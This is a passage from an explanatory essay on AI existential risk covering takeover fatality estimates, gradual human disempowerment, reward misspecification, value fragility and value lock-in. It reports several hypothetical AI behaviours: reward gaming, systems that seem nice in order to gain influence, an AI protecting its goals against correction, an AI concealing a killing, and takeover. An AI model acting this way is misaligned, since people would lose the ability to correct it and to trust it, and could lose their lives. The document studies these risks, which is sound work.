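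Even if an AI spent a little of its resources on keeping people alive, their lives may not be pleasant. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, notes that preserving the Earth takes more resources than preserving people. An AI that cared only very slightly about keeping us alive might boil the oceans and put everyone in a shelter. It might also scan people's brains and run the copies on a computer, which he thinks could take as little as a trillionth of its resources. This raises the same question as Moravec's robot surgeon, which is whether those people would have survived.

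### Would it care even slightly?

Even if keeping humans alive took few resources, an AI would have to be willing to use them for that. Christiano thinks an AI could easily come to care a little about the civilisation that made it, because the process that forms a mind's preferences is messy and few minds want just one thing. Language models make this somewhat plausible, since they learn from an enormous amount of writing by people who care about each other.

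Soares thinks that making a very capable AI care about us a tiny bit, in a way that lasts, is almost as hard as making it care a lot. He also doubts that slight care would take the right form. People who decided to preserve nature might still redesign it, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals. Similarly, an AI that was fond of something like humanity might replace us with an improved version, which Soares counts as killing us. He has a point, because many kinds of care wouldn't keep any actual person alive. But an AI could also simply prefer that existing people not die, and that preference wouldn't need to be strong, because keeping them alive would take so little of the AI's resources.

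An AI could also keep us in order to trade us, if it expected to meet aliens and some of them cared about species like ours. Some writers think it might even cooperate with distant civilisations it could never contact, because each side could predict how the other would treat the weak. Soares has called one version of this idea "mumbojumbo". He grants that an AI might plausibly store records of our brains and sell them to aliens, but says this isn't what people have in mind when they ask why it wouldn't just leave us alone. That seems right, and it would be odd to rely on trade with aliens for our survival.

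### How many people would die?

Greenblatt has tried to put numbers on this. He calls his estimates low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, but they show where the disagreement lies. He assumes that misaligned AI systems have seized effectively all power, and he defines extinction as everyone being dead within 300 years as a result. He also counts people as dead if the AI has altered their minds so drastically, without their consent, that they are no longer the same people.

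He starts with the danger from the AI's industry. He thinks it is 85 percent likely that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and 20 percent likely that a slight motive isn't enough, because the AI is impatient, is locked in a race or never acts on the motive. That gives about a 70 percent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that people are safe from its industry. After some adjustments, including one for an AI that cares much more than slightly, he arrives at the first row of this table.

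| Cause of death | How many die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead, or wants to do something to them that amounts to killing | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | On average, 25% of people | 5% |

Together these give about a 25 percent chance of extinction. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average. The expected share of humanity killed is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

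The conclusion depends almost entirely on the 85 percent chance that an AI would care at least slightly about people. A reader who commented on the notes found the framework reasonable but couldn't put that chance above 10 to 15 percent. Using 15 percent instead of 85 lowers the chance that people are safe from industry from about 70 percent to 12. People who agree on what an AI would give up by sparing humanity, and on how it would weigh that, can still reach opposite conclusions because they differ on this one guess about what AI systems will be like. No experiment has tested the guess on an AI with real power over people.

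The average of one half could come from many futures in which a large fraction of humanity dies, or from an even chance that either almost nobody dies or everybody does. In the second case, the risk of extinction would be twice what Greenblatt estimates. There are good reasons to expect something closer to this pattern. People would fight back if the oceans heated up, which would give an AI that had been content to ignore them a reason to kill them all. Societies also tend to withstand an attack until their defences give way, and then lose people very quickly, as when a defeated army can no longer protect a city or an epidemic overwhelms the hospitals. And it would be strange for an AI to avoid bloodshed during its takeover but then accept killing billions of people as a by-product of building factories.

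This argument is strongest against the idea that billions would die by accident while the rest lived on in peace. It is weaker when the takeover is violent from the start. An AI of modest power might kill a great many people to win, or fail after killing them, and then have no reason or no ability to kill more. The European conquest of the Americas brought death on an enormous scale but left millions of people living under foreign rule, though the conquerors had uses for the survivors and a superintelligence might have none.

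Soares told Christiano that he hadn't thought much about how likely the various fates were. He was arguing only that a *completely* indifferent AI would kill us, and he didn't claim high confidence that humanity would get no future at all, even on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. He cared more about losing the rest of the universe, which could otherwise have been full of flourishing lives. Another commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter argued that if death isn't nearly certain, people who say it is are misleading the public, just as climate activists would be if they said missing an emissions target would soon kill everyone.

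The objection has some force against a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the title isn't meant to express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might just save him. They still consider it overwhelmingly more likely that AI would kill everyone, and Christiano and Greenblatt reject that claim. But neither of them suggests taking the risk. Greenblatt thinks that lowering the estimated chance of extinction after a takeover from 90 percent to 10 percent probably shouldn't change what anyone does, and Christiano finds the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable at either figure.

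## Could people be displaced without any takeover?

In most scenarios where AI kills everyone, it seizes power first. But people could also lose control of their future by gradually handing it to AI, in steps that are each useful. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen even if no AI tried to gain power over anyone.

### Why institutions serve people

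Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures treat people fairly well on the whole, and argue that this is largely because these systems can't run without people. We influence them deliberately when we vote, strike or boycott a company, and also without trying, because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that we overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

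Someone in a rich country can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she can pay for it mainly because somebody wants her work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of national income for more than a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to harder ones. An AI that did nearly all mental work better and more cheaply would leave them far fewer jobs to move to. Companies would then pay less in wages, people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

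Governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Armed drones would remove that check. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to *rentier states*, which depend less on their citizens because they have income from sources such as oil.

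Cultures have depended on people too. An idea that ruins the people who believe it tends to disappear with them, which has limited how harmful a lasting idea can be. If AI systems wrote and passed on most of what people read, a harmful idea could spread without any healthy believers. A small precedent is Sydney, a moody, hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Even models from other companies now slip into Sydney-like behaviour after a few lines of prompting.

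### A state that no longer lives on wages

A hypothetical example illustrates how this could affect citizens' bargaining power. Suppose a country raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion from taxes on wages and $20 billion from taxes on company profits. AI then takes over most of the work. Revenue doubles to $200 billion, but wage taxes now provide only $10 billion of it. Both before and after the change, citizens demand something that would cost the government $10 billion, and threaten a general strike that would halve that year's wage taxes.

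| Invented example | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| Revenue from wages | $80 billion (80%) | $10 billion (5%) |
| Loss from the strike | $40 billion (40% of revenue) | $5 billion (2.5% of revenue) |
| Cost of giving in | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Cheaper choice for the government | Give in | Sit out the strike |

A government that cared only about money would give in before the change and refuse afterwards, even though it would be twice as rich by then. The table also understates the difference, because before the change a strike by railway and power workers would stop companies from making profits, and the government would lose some of its revenue from those profits too. After the change, AI would keep the trains and power stations running.

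Now suppose the government shares out the new wealth by paying households $100 billion a year. People might live better than before, but the government could threaten to stop the payments, and people would have little leverage over it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden. Redistribution replaces the lost wages, but it makes people depend on the state's goodwill when the state has less financial reason to help them.

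Governments care about more than revenue. Pensioners have no labour to withhold, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway was already a settled democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. But in both cases the country still needs people's work, so neither shows how well voting protects people when nobody's work is needed. The example shows that AI could remove one restraint on bad government, which doesn't mean that the government would turn bad.

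### How one loss leads to another

If one institution fails, the others might correct it. Voters could elect a government that regulates the companies, for example. But companies can also influence governments and voters, Kulveit and colleagues argue. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies could use theirs to weaken the rules that protect human jobs, then use the extra profit to lobby for even weaker rules.

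Everyone involved may have a sensible reason for what they do. A company that makes a manager check every decision is slower than a rival that doesn't. A student who expects AI to replace translators doesn't train as one, so employers find fewer good translators and rely more on AI. A country that restricts AI to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind its neighbours, and the strongest economies could then be the ones whose citizens have the least say. People could be displaced this way even if nobody wanted it and every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

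Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but decide less and less. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal in the states around them. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to get food and shelter in a world that appears very wealthy.

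### From lost influence to extinction

Extinction would come through absolute disempowerment. AI-run businesses could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, which would make necessities more expensive. As people's share of spending shrank, companies would stop making some of the things people need, and might let the supply chains for those things decay. Kulveit and colleagues devote only a few paragraphs to this, and conclude that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes". Others are more confident. One of the paper's co-authors, Krueger (2026), wrote that extinction could come quickly or gradually and could be more likely than not. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his blog post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people are unlikely to survive for long once AIs control the future.

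This is the weakest step in the argument, because people need much less to survive than to stay in charge. If a person can survive on $1,000 a year, keeping 8.3 billion people alive costs $8.3 trillion a year, or about 8 percent of a world economy of $100 trillion. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger and prices stayed the same, that would be less than 0.1 percent, so people could lose 99.9 percent of the world's income and still survive, provided they shared what was left.

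But AI businesses might drive up the price of land and energy. If necessities became a hundred times more expensive as a result, survival would again take about 8 percent of the world's income, and people who had kept only a thousandth of it would starve. The argument therefore works only if the price of necessities keeps rising much faster than people's income until nobody is left. People who owned farmland or controlled a government would probably survive even a severe famine. Rising hunger would also give everyone a far stronger reason to act than a slow loss of influence does.

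Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the earlier story of an economy that lets people starve, has an answer to part of this. Kulveit and colleagues report that he expects automated industries to become able to sustain themselves without people. The industries' pollution, resource use or wars could then kill everyone, including the rich. This route also requires absolute disempowerment, because people must already be unable to shut the industries down. But the paper's main conclusion doesn't depend on extinction, since permanent disempowerment could itself be an existential catastrophe.

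### When the numbers look good

Paul Christiano had described a similar decline six years earlier, but blamed it on AI that pursues the wrong goals. He argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that AI would be most helpful with goals that people can measure quickly. Police can learn by trial and error how to reduce reported crimes, but they have a much harder time learning whether they are preventing crime. The number of reports is a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in for what people want, like the points in the boat race. Police could reduce it by discouraging victims from reporting crimes.

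Christiano expected people to notice such problems at first and choose better measures. As society grew more complicated, they would need AI to help them do this, and that AI would also be optimizing for something measurable. In this scenario, which he called "going out with a whimper", companies, police forces and lawmakers would all look more successful while people understood less and less of what was happening.

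The second half of his essay describes how years of peaceful displacement could end "with a bang", in a takeover. Training might produce some systems that seek influence and behave well only as long as that brings them more of it. Then a war or a cyberattack might cause many automated systems to fail together, and those seeking influence would no longer gain by cooperating. Or a general might give an order and find that the automated army ignores it.

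### When the systems break down

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a *decisive* risk, in which one superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, with an *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots follow. Governments can't restore order because nobody trusts official information. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

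Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread and disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a local crisis could become global, but not why the damage would be permanent. The world recovered from the pandemic, partly because some of the same connections let scientists share research and companies ship vaccines.

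Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment call for different precautions. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, institutions fail, so spare power lines and better monitoring would help. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, the electricity stays on and the economy grows, but institutions no longer depend on people. Making them more reliable wouldn't solve that problem and could make it harder for people to change course.

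### When selection decides

Selection could keep displacement going even if most people disliked it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued in a 2023 paper, "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans", that evolutionary pressures tend to favour selfish species. Kulveit and colleagues summarise him as saying that these species are likely to include future AIs, which may lead to human extinction.

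Selection requires only that competitors differ and grow at different rates. Suppose that companies that let AI make every decision account for 1 percent of an industry and grow 10 percent a year relative to their rivals. They will make up half the industry after about 48 years, even if no other company copies them. If they grow 50 percent a year relative to their rivals, it will take a little over 11 years. Governments would have decades to pass a law if the advantage were small, but might not have enough time if it were large.

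But selection favours whatever makes more copies of itself in a particular environment, and people still control much of the environment for AI. Breeders made gentle dogs out of wolves by choosing which animals had puppies. Customers, insurers and regulators could likewise make selfish AI unprofitable. Christiano points out, however, that if people keep the systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way for a system to gain influence. Selection would help people only if they could tell systems that are nice from those that only seem nice, and only while they still did the choosing.

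### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds it implausible that society would slide towards disempowerment without serious opposition. He criticises Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, for describing only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that they leave out people who understand what is happening and would slow the process by organising against it.

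The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for limits on the use of AI, and other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to poison training data. Jedlička thinks such resistance could grow, partly because AI threatens skilled professionals who may be good at organising. People whose livelihoods depend on AI might form a bloc to defend it, and the two sides might fight. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide slide toward displacement less likely.

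His term *social singularity* refers to a point at which people react so strongly to the prospect of extremely powerful AI that they change how they develop or govern it. The reaction could come before the technology does, and might prevent it.

Jedlička's examples also show how resistance can fail. The Luddites didn't stop the power loom, and he acknowledges that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Kulveit and colleagues do briefly discuss revolt, suggesting that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down. Christiano also expected popular movements for reform, but thought they would be badly directed and that countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

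Much depends on when people resist. In the invented state, a strike was very powerful before AI replaced the workers and nearly useless afterwards. Jedlička is right that the process probably won't be smooth, and early opposition could well change its course. But a conflict that begins after governments no longer need workers or human soldiers might speed up people's disempowerment. He accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment.

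### Owners, voters and honest advisers

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that even if wages disappeared, people would by default keep owning companies, land and shares, and could have AI invest the income for them. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, voters could tax it at more than 50 percent and share it out. People would still be the customers, so they could refuse to pay for a culture that harmed them.

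Another question in the notes is how the leaders of the United States and China, or the heads of the big AI companies, could lose power without noticing. If their AI were aligned, they could ask a truthful and extremely capable adviser where things were heading. They would be few enough to make a deal, and the slow pace would give them time. The notes conclude that gradual disempowerment is most convincing either when the AI is misaligned or when it leaves a small group of people in charge. Their rough guess is that a future in which aligned AI leaves *everybody* without power is about a tenth as likely as either of those.

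Kulveit replied in the comments that ownership on paper may not bring control. Shares have value only while a state enforces property rights, so owners would depend on the state as much as anyone. The British tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but he has very little say in how the government spends it. In his 2019 essay, Christiano similarly warns that investors might own very profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while their advisers manipulated them into believing it had worked.

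Wealth doesn't guarantee cultural influence either. Kulveit gives the example of anonymous accounts on X, run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no money, that influence what Elon Musk thinks. AI systems that produced most of what people read could shape what those people want without owning anything.

He also asked whom an aligned AI would be aligned *with*. A government's AI might serve the institution, and its human leaders would end up approving decisions they hadn't made. If the AI served the president personally instead, the country would be moving toward dictatorship.

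Another commenter pointed out a problem with the comparison to kings. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were executed, and later kings gave up power partly because they remembered this. That history looks more like a takeover in a few countries followed by surrender in the others than like a gradual, peaceful loss of power.

The objection works well against the claim that everyone would lose power, because leaders with honest advisers and strong armies would be hard to push aside by accident. It is less reassuring for everyone else. The same reasoning leaves a small number of owners and officials in control, which the notes acknowledge is a real danger. For a nurse whose vote was ignored, it might make little difference that some other people still held power.

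The adviser also has to be honest, and people have to want honesty. The notes' best counterargument is a scenario in which customers prefer AI that flatters them, companies stop selling models that make them look bad, and people come to believe that machines ought to inherit the world. Eventually even the companies' own staff have no truthful AI to consult. The author found this more convincing than expected but still thought it unlikely, because models have to be truthful wherever users can check their answers, and that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects.

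### What the jobs figures can tell us

Labour-market data from 2026 can test only the beginning of this argument. They can show whether employers are hiring fewer people for work that AI does well, whether pay in those jobs is falling, and which workers lose out first. Showing that AI is responsible is harder, since companies also cut jobs because of weak sales or bad decisions. Jedlička adds that the true cause may matter less politically than whom the public blames.

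Healthy economic figures would be compatible with both a harmless future and the one Kulveit and colleagues fear. In a simple model they present, wages rise while AI is taking over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. A lasting fall in the share of national income that goes to workers would be stronger evidence for their argument, though it wouldn't show that people had lost political influence.

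To find that out, they suggest measuring other things, such as how many major company decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand.

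## What goes wrong when an AI acts on distorted or coldly calculated values?

People who hand their decisions to AI might be content with the result as long as it decides as they would want. But its values could go wrong in four ways, even if everyone stays alive. Suppose an AI runs a country's schools:

- It could learn the wrong values. Developers reward it for better exam results, and it learns to send weak pupils home on exam day.
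- Its values could be incomplete. It teaches well, but nobody mentioned play, so it abolishes breaks.
- Its values could change later. After ten years of angry parents, it cares more about avoiding complaints than about children.
- Its values could be frozen. It teaches what adults believed in 2030, and in 2130 nobody can alter the syllabus.

Better training might keep the weak pupils in the exam room, but it wouldn't help anyone change a frozen syllabus.

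### Wrong rewards and wrong lessons

The boat that circled for points is a case of *reward mis-specification*, in which developers reward something other than what they want. Thorstad also describes an agent that had to water tomatoes in a simple simulation. Its developers rewarded it for having few dry tomatoes in view, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

The system that kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the reward is correct but the system learns a different goal. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but the goal it learned was to collect keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

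Developers can tell these failures apart by looking at the score. The agent with the bucket gets a perfect score, so more training would only strengthen the habit. The key collector scores badly wherever keys are plentiful, so training it in such places would probably correct the behavior. But developers can't train a system in every situation where people will use it.

Thorstad doubts that such failures will grow into catastrophes. Many of the examples involve very simple systems, and he expects these mistakes to become rarer as systems learn from more of human knowledge. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, also takes some comfort from how well current systems apply their training to new situations, even if strange drives produce their good behaviour.

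Thorstad asks whether an AI would permanently disempower humanity, but value drift can do a lot of damage through much smaller errors. A system that decides benefit claims for fifty million people could ruin many lives through a misplaced rule without seeking power.

### A cure for cancer

Thorstad quotes Stuart Russell's story about an AI that pursues a good aim by a monstrous method. Someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because a patient dies every 3.5 seconds. Within hours, the system has read all the medical literature and thought of millions of untested compounds. Within weeks, it has given every living person several kinds of tumour so that it can test the compounds on them, because this is the fastest way to find a cure.

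The system has no malice towards its patients. The request mentioned a cure and speed, and the system gave no weight to anything else.

The machine also calculates lives badly. One cancer death every 3.5 seconds comes to about 9 million a year. If the tumours killed just 1 percent of the world's 8.3 billion people, 83 million would die, more than nine years' worth of cancer deaths. A machine trying to minimise deaths would therefore reject the plan unless it brought the cure forward by more than nine years.

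But counting lives would still allow a smaller experiment. Cancer kills about 24,700 people a day at Russell's rate, so a machine that only counted lives would give fatal tumours to a thousand unwilling people if this brought the cure forward by a day. Protecting those people requires a rule against using them this way.

Even GPT-4o rejected this plan when Thorstad suggested it, so a careless instruction alone probably wouldn't make a modern system behave this way. The system would also have to ignore what the speaker obviously meant but didn't say.

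### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the designers of AI systems with people who draft contracts. Both have to turn what they want into instructions, and neither can think of everything. A builder knows not to brick up a neighbour's front door even if the contract doesn't mention it, but an AI that acts only on its stated objective has no reason to avoid doing so.

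*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes such a system mathematically. In the model, people care about L features of the world and always prefer more of each, but the objective they give a robot includes only J of these features, where J is less than L. The features compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum.

Their first theorem applies to any objective that always rewards more of the features it includes. If the robot's work settles into a final state, every feature the objective omits will be at its minimum.

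The proof is that if some of an omitted feature is left, the robot could raise its score by taking a little of it and using the freed resources to increase a feature that counts, so it hasn't finished.

For example, suppose a planner divides people's 16 waking hours between work and leisure. Each hour of work produces one unit of output, and the planner's score is the output alone. People value both, and value an extra hour of either more when they have little of it. Their utility, a number for how well off they are, is

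U = √(hours of work) + √(hours of leisure)

They start with 4 hours of work and 12 of leisure.

| Hours of work | Hours of leisure | Planner's score | People's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 5.46 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 5.66 |
| 12 | 4 | 12 | 5.46 |
| 15 | 1 | 15 | 4.87 |
| 16 | 0 | 16 | 4.00 |

The planner makes people better off at first. By the time they work twelve hours a day, they have lost everything they gained, yet the planner keeps increasing their hours until they have no leisure. Its score rises throughout, so anyone watching only the score would think things were going well.

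If better technology made each hour of work ten times as productive, the planner would gain even more by turning the last hour of leisure into work. Real workers need rest to work well, so a sensible planner would allow them some, but only as much as increased their output.

In this example, the damage stops when leisure reaches zero. Other things, such as pollution or a country's debts, can get much worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is that if an omitted feature can fall far enough, pursuing a fixed, incomplete objective will eventually push people's utility to or below any given level, however low.

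The theorem's condition is roughly that pushing the world in any direction eventually becomes either impossible or undesirable. This usually holds when people get less and less from each extra unit of something. It would fail if an hour of work were always worth exactly as much to people as an hour of leisure, because then trading one for the other could never do harm. Within the model, the condition is both necessary and sufficient.

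Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a website that ranks posts by advertising revenue and quality of engagement but ignores the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Its users benefit at first but end up worse off than when they started. The same thing happens whichever two of the four features the site ranks by.

One of the two suggested remedies is to forbid the robot to change anything its objective doesn't mention. A planner that had to leave people's leisure alone couldn't do harm by taking it away. But people would have to describe many things for the robot to leave alone, and they could forget some of them, which was the original problem.

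The other remedy is to keep updating the objective. When people work four hours a day, rewarding output makes sense, because another hour of work is worth more to them than the leisure they give up. At eight hours the two are worth the same, so people should stop the planner. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this kind of supervision can keep improving people's lives if the AI doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or interfere when they change its objective. An AI that protected its goals, as Bostrom expects many would, might violate the last condition.

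The theorem is a convincing warning about any powerful system with a fixed list of targets. Language models may not be like this, since they learn about things like leisure and front doors whether or not an instruction mentions them. The theorem matters most for language models when developers or customers train them hard on a few things that are easy to measure.

### Four patients and two ventilators

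Cold calculation is a special case of leaving something out, in which the omitted features are rights, consent and context. An invented case shows what the omission changes. During an epidemic, a hospital has two ventilators and four patients who will die without one:

- a retired teacher, who would gain 9 years of life on average, and is already on a ventilator and wants to stay on it;
- a student, who would gain 45 years but has refused ventilation, fully understanding what this means;
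- a nurse, who would gain 40 years and wants a ventilator;
- a baker, who would gain 15 years because a disability shortens his life, and who also wants one.

A program that maximises life-years disconnects the teacher and ventilates the student by force. Each row of the table after the first adds one restriction.

| Rule | Who gets the ventilators | Expected years gained |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise life-years | Student and nurse | 85 |
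| Also respect refusals | Nurse and baker | 55 |
| Also disconnect nobody who objects | Teacher and nurse | 49 |
| Also give those still waiting an equal chance | Teacher, and the nurse or the baker by coin toss | 36.5 |

Respecting the student's refusal loses 30 years of life, but hardly anyone would force a machine on him to save them. The coin toss is more controversial. Without it, the baker will always lose to anyone healthier, so the disability that already makes his life harder will also count against him in the queue. But tossing a coin means the hospital may save the baker when it could have given the nurse 25 more years.

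Utilitarians, who think the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall, can make a good case for counting. The coin toss loses an average of 12.5 years of somebody's life, so if hospitals faced the same choice 100,000 times, they would lose 1.25 million years, or more than 15,000 eighty-year lifetimes. Calculation can also be fairer than judgment, because a doctor may favour a patient who is rich or charming, whereas in a calculation a year of a cleaner's life counts the same as a year of a minister's.

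A thoughtful utilitarian wouldn't use the first rule, because people would be terrified of hospitals that disconnected patients, and many would stay away and die at home. A utilitarian who counts these effects may choose something close to the third or fourth row.

But this protects consent only when violating it has bad effects. If the student still refused, and a program could disconnect the teacher and make her death look natural, nobody else would be frightened, and the sum would again favour the nurse and the baker over her. A very capable AI might be good at keeping such secrets. Someone who thinks the teacher has a claim to her ventilator will want the AI to respect that claim even when nobody would find out.

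You may not be able to tell which rule a program follows from its record in ordinary cases. If the student hadn't refused and nobody was on a ventilator yet, the first three rules would all choose the student and the nurse. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who makes the same point about whole moral systems. They mostly agree about everyday questions, such as whether to steal from the poor, because people designed them to fit the same intuitions, but they recommend very different things in extreme situations.

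### Is value fragile?

Few people expect an AI to learn human values perfectly, so it matters a lot whether approximate values would be good enough. Yudkowsky thinks they wouldn't be, and writes in *Value is Fragile* that a future without a detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth".

Yudkowsky imagines minds that have all but one of our values. A mind that never got bored might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that cared about feelings, but not about what they refer to, might feel that it had helped a friend without helping anyone. A mind that cared about everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure this is possible.

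Some people reply that they would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings with strange interests, and Yudkowsky says he would too. But he thinks this open-mindedness is itself a human value, and that a machine without it, such as one built only to make paperclips, would have no reason to create such a galaxy.

Three examples don't show that every small error is fatal. The closest Carlsmith has found to a general argument is a version of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim at it. A slightly wrong measure of value may match the right one in familiar situations, but a powerful AI would search far beyond those for the highest possible score, and what it found might have no real value. In the planner's case, output was a good guide only up to eight hours of work.

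Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, and points out that it seems to apply to human beings too. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky considers almost worthless. If small differences in values are enough to ruin the future, most people would ruin it for each other. The economist Robin Hanson makes a related point about our descendants, whose values may differ greatly from ours even without AI. Either human beings are very dangerous to one another's ideals, or a mind can differ somewhat from us and still create a future we would like.

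The researcher Katja Grace objects more directly in *But exactly how complex and fragile?*. She argues that the errors Yudkowsky describes are the kind people make when they write a list of values by hand. Someone describing a face from memory might forget the nostrils, but a program that has learned from many pictures of faces will hardly ever leave them out. Similarly, an AI that had learned what human flourishing looks like from many examples would probably not leave out consciousness.

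A commenter on her essay doubts the comparison, because an AI that tries to maximise something will look for flaws in its own model of morality and exploit them. A program that aims for a typical face can draw a convincing one, but if it searches for the picture that its face detector scores highest, it may find something that isn't a face. Approximate values are therefore much safer in an AI that imitates good behaviour than in one that tries to maximise a score.

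Grace also objects that the argument assumes the AI takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever. If it gains influence slowly, people can keep correcting it. People already use law and social pressure to restrain companies and politicians whose aims differ from the public's. She thinks the outcome depends on whether people can correct AI faster than its influence grows, which nobody can work out from the definition of value.

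In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) defend a milder kind of fragility. They use "eutopia" to mean a future nearly as good as the best we could realistically achieve. They imagine a society where war has ended, nature has recovered, and a hundred billion happy people are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others.

Even this society could waste most of its potential through one moral error. It might own conscious digital beings and treat them as software. Or it might give them votes, and they might become so numerous that human values lost all influence. It might also fill the world with blissful beings who have no friends and know nothing. Whether that would be a triumph or a terrible waste depends on what well-being is. Philosophers disagree about this, but their disagreement has made little practical difference so far, because things like health and money help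 people on nearly any account of well-being.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest thinking of a future's value as a product of many factors. If a future scores 90 percent on each of ten factors, the product is only about 35 percent. If it scores 100 percent on nine factors and zero on the tenth, the product is zero, even though the average is 90 percent in both cases.

Whether we should multiply is itself a moral question. Someone who thinks a free and happy society is good enough won't call it a failure because it could have been better. People may also hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them.

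Yudkowsky is right that losing one value completely could be a disaster, but he hasn't shown that a learned approximation would lose one. Grace's objection is strong as long as people can still correct their mistakes. They could lose that ability if an AI's values changed without their noticing, or if someone made its values permanent.

### Values that change later

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden and colleagues explain why an AI's values might change as it learns. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Such a system has to keep learning facts and better ways of working. If it stored its goals separately, it might learn without changing them. But its values may instead work like people's, which seem to be stored in a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, all of which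 experience can alter.

Suppose an AI manages a care home and starts out devoted to the residents. Each month it adopts whatever led to fewer complaints the month before. Residents complain less when they are drowsy, so the AI gradually increases their doses of sedatives. An inspector would see almost no change from one month to the next, but would see much more by comparing the AI with a saved copy from five years earlier.

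The care home AI itself has little reason to notice the problem. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that reality "hits back" at wrong beliefs but not at wrong values. An engineer who is mistaken about the strength of steel will find out when her bridge falls, but if a manager comes to value quiet above company, the resulting quiet home gives the manager no sign of a mistake.

Forbidding all change would be a mistake too, because some changes are improvements. The saved copy can show that the values have changed, but people still have to decide which version was better.

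### Values that can't change

Value lock-in removes that decision. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compares the present to molten glass, which people can shape until it sets. In a review of the book, *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, Stein explains MacAskill's argument that we should keep the glass molten. Future people will probably understand more than we do, just as we understand some things that past generations didn't, so we shouldn't impose our judgments on them.

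Nobody has ever made a society's values permanent. Finnveden and colleagues think advanced AI could make this possible by removing the main things that have ended regimes in the past.

| What has changed past regimes | Example | Why it might not work against AI |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A regime that dominated the whole world would have no foreign rivals |
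| Death of leaders | New leaders changed the direction of Soviet and Chinese communism | AI systems needn't age, and copies can survive accidents |
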